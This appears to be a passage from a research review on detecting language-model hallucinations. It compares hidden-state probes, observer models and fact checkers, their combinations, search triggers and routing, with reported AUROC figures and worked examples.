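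### What observers imply about self-knowledge

If a probe on a smaller model that had no part in writing an answer detects the answer's errors equally well, the signal need not come from any awareness in the model that wrote it. The signal may arise whenever a capable model processes text that conflicts with a source or with what it has learned. This would weaken the case for describing a successful probe as evidence that a model knows when it is wrong, as researchers often do. If the models in *PARALLAX* did process other models' answers, its scores of about 0.88 on HaluBench are further evidence that the signal need not come from the model that wrote the answer.

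The observers' results don't disprove self-knowledge, however. RAGTruth gives the observer the source passages, so it only has to compare the answer with them. When a model answers from memory, its hidden states may contain information that no observer's do, such as how little it has learned about an obscure person like Brenda Johnston. A fair test would use the same answers and apply the same classifier to the hidden states of the model that wrote them and of equally capable observers. If the classifier did better with the writer's states on answers from memory, that would support self-knowledge. Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe the writers' own states.

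Directly asking the observer model whether any part of the answer lacked support gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. The researchers infer that the hidden state contains information that the model's verdict doesn't use. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the question was a single untested prompt with no examples. Some of the gap may exist because the probe learned RAGTruth's particular standard for hallucination from those labels.

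Observers remove a major practical limitation of probes, the need for access to the writer's hidden states, so a company could check a closed model's output with a small open one. When the researchers left one writer out of training, the probe lost at most about 0.02 AUROC on that writer's answers. It also transferred to HaluEval better than the earlier detectors did between datasets, scoring 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. HaluEval's artificial errors may have made this easier.

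### Small models and old answers

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The largest model has 72 billion parameters in *PARALLAX*, 70 billion in Lee and colleagues' study, and 30 billion in Yao and colleagues' study. The observers have at most 14 billion.

Detection could get easier or harder as models grow, because larger models gave clearer signals on supplied answers but also made a greater share of consistent errors. The observer results include a 2023 version of GPT-4, which hallucinated in 42 of its 450 test answers. On those 450 answers, the largest observer's probe had an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.894 for all writers together. With the default threshold, the probe's F1 score on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only about 0.40. A stronger writer that makes fewer mistakes would need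 a new threshold, and choosing one requires labelled examples of its rare errors.

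## What is gained by combining fact checking with probes?

Combining a fact checker with a probe can catch errors that one of them would miss, but the measured gains are modest. The best combinations scored about 3 to 8 AUROC points higher than their better component alone, but they either used the model's token probabilities instead of a probe or checked answers against supplied passages instead of the wider world. Pairing a Wikipedia checker with a detector that reads hidden states added almost nothing. Except where noted, the evidence in this section concerns false factual claims.

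### Why the two might complement each other

A probe can often detect that the model recalled nothing about an obscure subject, even when sources contain little about it. Fact checking can catch popular misconceptions, which sources cover well and probes are worst at detecting. For example, a probe would probably flag the invented birthplace of Brenda Johnston, which no encyclopedia is likely to mention, but it might miss the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which a fact checker could correct using any encyclopedia.

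Cheang and colleagues recommend adding fact checkers to detectors that read hidden states, but they didn't test the combination. Zhang and colleagues, who built the fact checker KnowHalu, argued in 2024 that hidden-state methods struggle where a model's knowledge is inadequate. But in later tests by Cheang and colleagues, probes detected errors from inadequate knowledge better than other errors.

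The idea that fact checkers and probes catch errors the other misses is still a hypothesis. Many web pages repeat popular misconceptions, and models learn from those pages, so a checker and a probe may both accept the same false claim. A direct test would run both on the same claims, group the claims by how well known their subjects are, and count the false claims that both miss.

### One hundred false claims

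Suppose a model makes 900 true claims and 100 false ones. A fact checker and a probe each catch 60 of the false claims and wrongly flag 45 (5%) of the true ones. If we flag every claim that either detector flags, the number of false claims we catch depends on how much the detectors' misses overlap. If their misses are independent, the probe misses 40% of the 40 false claims that the checker misses, so both miss 16 and together they catch 84.

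The false alarms add up too. If they are also independent, the pair flags 5% of the true claims plus 5% of the remaining 95%, which makes 9.75%, or about 88 claims. Flagging a claim only when both detectors object leaves about two false alarms but catches far fewer errors, unless the misses coincide:

| How the misses relate | Caught if either objects | Precision if either objects | Caught only if both object |
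|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same claims | 60 | 41% | 60 |
| Misses are independent | 84 | 49% | 36 |
| No claim escapes both | 100 | 53% | 20 |

A single detector could also catch more false claims with a lower threshold, so only part of the rise from 60 to 84 comes from combining the two. If its scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 73 false claims with the same 88 false alarms, so the second detector adds about 11. If both detectors miss the same claims, lowering the threshold of one works better than adding the other.

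The hypothesis predicts a result between the last two rows. Suppose 50 of the false claims are inventions about obscure subjects and 50 are popular misconceptions. The probe catches 45 of the inventions and 15 of the misconceptions, while the checker catches 15 of the inventions and 45 of the misconceptions. If misses are independent within each group, the pair misses about seven claims and catches the other 93.

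### Both kinds of detector on the same answers

Su and colleagues came closest to testing the combination directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answer six sets of 500 questions, then ran four fact checkers that search Wikipedia and 13 detectors that use the model's own signals on the same answers. When one method was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind.

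The 63% is roughly what independent errors would produce, although Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of detector are complementary. Their published averages fit a typical mixed pair in which one detector is wrong on 26% of answers, the other on 40%, and both on about 11.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10.4%. This rough calculation from averages over many pairs suggests that a checker and a model-based detector fail independently, rather than each tending to succeed where the other fails.

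Most of the 13 detectors measure token uncertainty or disagreement between samples. Su and colleagues combined only one hidden-state detector with a checker: MIND, a classifier that reads the last layer. The table averages their AUROCs over the six question sets:

| Detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Checker with a language model as judge | 0.618 | 0.684 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.715 | 0.661 |
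| Average of these two scores | 0.705 | 0.727 |
| Checker first, token uncertainty if it finds no evidence | 0.790 | 0.725 |
| Checker with a small trained classifier as judge | 0.721 | 0.660 |
| MIND | 0.691 | 0.603 |
| Average of these two scores | 0.717 | 0.667 |

The method in the fourth row addresses the coverage problem by using the fact checker's verdict when the checker has evidence and the model's own uncertainty otherwise. It scored 7 points higher than the better of the two methods alone on Llama and 4 points higher on Qwen.

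Adding MIND changed the checker's score by less than a point for either model. On PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, it lowered the score from 0.814 to 0.806 for Llama and from 0.752 to 0.684 for Qwen. MIND was a fairly weak detector in these tests, so a good probe on a middle layer might add more. Su and colleagues do not report costs.

### What averaging adds and what it costs

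Rathmayr and colleagues measured both accuracy and time. Their task was to detect answers that supplied passages don't support, so their results don't show how well a combination handles claims that no source covers. They combined their observer probe with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported words, using the formula

combined score = 0.45 × text score + 0.55 × probe score.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
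|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on a 3-billion-parameter observer | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and the smaller observer | 0.915 | 0.809 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect and the larger observer | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms |

The combination that uses less compute beat the larger probe alone and took less time. The times for combinations assume that both parts run at once on separate processors without slowing each other down. In a trial on two processors, the combinations took a third longer than these times. If its parts ran one after the other, the combination that uses less compute would take about 141 ms, still less than the larger probe.

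Each part did better on a different task. LettuceDetect was slightly ahead on business descriptions (0.897 against 0.880 for the larger probe) but far behind on summaries (0.746 against 0.838). Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights using the test data. With equal weights, AUROC stayed at 0.924, but F1 fell to 0.804.

In another arrangement, which appeared to need less compute, the probe judged only the answers that LettuceDetect was unsure about. This raised AUROC by 2 to 3 points over LettuceDetect alone but lowered the best achievable F1 by 3 to 4 points. The two detectors' scores have different distributions, so no single threshold suited the combined scores.

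A second check can also add a lot of expense for little gain in accuracy. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cheap text checker that passes the claims it is least certain about to a leading language model. Passing on 30% of the claims made the system 61 times as expensive as the cheap checker alone. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The share of unsupported claims that the system wrongly approved fell from 23.2% to 19.2%, but the statistical evidence for that improvement was borderline.

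### Searching only when a probe raises doubt

Searching uses most of the resources needed for fact checking, so several systems search only when the model's uncertainty seems high. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists three that use the model's internal states to decide when to search: CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR. In the example above, the probe flags 60 false claims and 45 true ones, so the checker would look up 105 claims instead of 1,000.

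However, this arrangement can't catch any error that the probe fails to flag. If the hypothesis is right, the errors that reach the checker are mostly inventions that no source mentions, while most misconceptions, which sources can contradict, never reach it. With the numbers above, a checker that flags only contradicted claims would catch 27 of the 100 errors, compared with 60 if it checked everything. Checking every claim first and using the probe when the source doesn't cover it catches more errors, but saves no searches.

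Training the probe for a different purpose can reduce this problem. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) simulated a system that must find outdated facts but can look up only 20% of all facts. An ordinary correctness probe found 29% of the outdated facts, not much better than the 20% expected from random lookups. This fits the view that probes detect recall, since a model recalls an outdated fact much as it recalls a current one.

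A probe trained on hidden states from the same position to detect that a fact had changed caught 63%, compared with 45% for token uncertainty. This probe needed lookups for 20% of facts to reach the accuracy that token uncertainty reached with 29%. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the correctness probe had not learned to use.

A model's token probabilities can sometimes determine when to search, without a probe. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) had a model write a short draft and searched only if its token probabilities showed enough uncertainty. This cut searches by 70% to 90% compared with always searching, and answers were at least as accurate. They studied answering questions rather than checking finished answers, but a probe that triggers searches should have to beat this simpler rule.

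*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also searches when a model is certain but gives inconsistent explanations. This helps with some overconfident errors, but a misconception that the model repeats confidently and consistently could still go unchecked.

A probe can also help train a model to search selectively. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model could answer a question without searching. During training, the model received a larger reward for a correct direct answer when the probe predicted success. It also received a larger reward for a correct answer after a search when the probe predicted failure and the answer seemed to depend on the retrieved text. In the main comparisons, the trained models searched less than other search systems and had competitive accuracy. Training changes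 a model's hidden states, so the researchers had to refit the probe periodically.

### Sending doubtful questions to a stronger model

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a probe to choose which model should answer a question. (This method is unrelated to the DRIFT probe in *PARALLAX*.) The probe reads the question's hidden states at one middle layer and estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly. If the estimate is high, the user gets the model's answer; otherwise, the question goes to a stronger model or to one that can search.

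The probe adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed for one token, and it can run while the model starts answering. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC on four datasets was 0.82 to 0.87 when it used only the question, and 0.87 to 0.94 when it also used the answer.

Bhatnagar and colleagues measured only what happens when the system declines to answer, because they didn't run a stronger model. On TriviaQA, they report that dropping the least certain 20% of questions raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%, so the model must have answered about 62% of the dropped questions correctly. A stronger model that got 90% of those questions right would bring overall accuracy to about 91%, while one that got fewer than about 62% right would lower it below 85.7%. The 85.7% figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives this model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%.

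Systems that use a language model to decide which answers to accept have a similar weakness. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested this on mathematics, so their results concern reasoning errors. On school word problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model but 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's subtler mistakes.

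On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected about 15% of the correct ones. These would go to the expensive model unnecessarily.

### Training a probe on a checker's verdicts

A developer can also use the fact checker only during training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro label claims by searching the web, then trained probes on Gemma-3-12B to predict those labels. When a probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the result, and the scores are rewards for further training.

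The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model hallucinating less by default. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. Scoring a repair with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with Gemini.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) also trains a probe on a checker's labels, so the probe needs no search or judge once trained. Such a probe can score claims that no source covers, but if the checker labelled a false claim as true, the probe learns to accept similar ones.

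### Which designs work with closed models

The designs differ in what they need access to:

| Design | Hidden states | Outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Probe decides what to look up | The model that writes the answer | For flagged claims |
| Probe sends questions to a stronger model | The first model only | Only if the stronger system searches |
| Combined score | The writer or an observer | For every claim |
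| Probe trained on a checker's verdicts | The model that the probe was trained on | Only during training |

*Fast or Better?* (2025) calls search triggers based on internal states impractical for many applications because those applications rely on closed models. A router like DRIFT avoids part of this problem, since only the cheaper first model has to be open.

To get a combined score for a closed model's answer, an open observer model can read the answer, as in the tests by Rathmayr and colleagues. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) took the same approach and found that the observer's model family mattered more than its size. But both studies gave the observer a source text to compare with the answer, so they don't show that this works when a closed model answers from memory.

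For such answers, a user could instead use the subject's popularity, which was almost as good as a probe at detecting errors about unfamiliar people.

### When the conclusion is new and the model is confident

A checker that looks up facts and a probe trained on factual errors can both miss a confident reasoning error. For example, a model may recall the birth and death dates of Marie Curie and Albert Einstein correctly but wrongly conclude that Curie lived longer. The checker may find no source that compares their lifespans, and the probe may not flag the conclusion because the dates are correct. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that their probe can't detect logical errors.

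A probe trained on reasoning problems might help, but probes trained on final answers, as is usual, missed most failures caused by a single step. Catching the error reliably requires testing the inference, for example with a program that subtracts the dates or, in mathematics, with a proof checker such as Lean. If the inference can't be translated into formal terms, a person or another model has to judge it, and Rajput and colleagues found that a model can often accept a convincing mistake.
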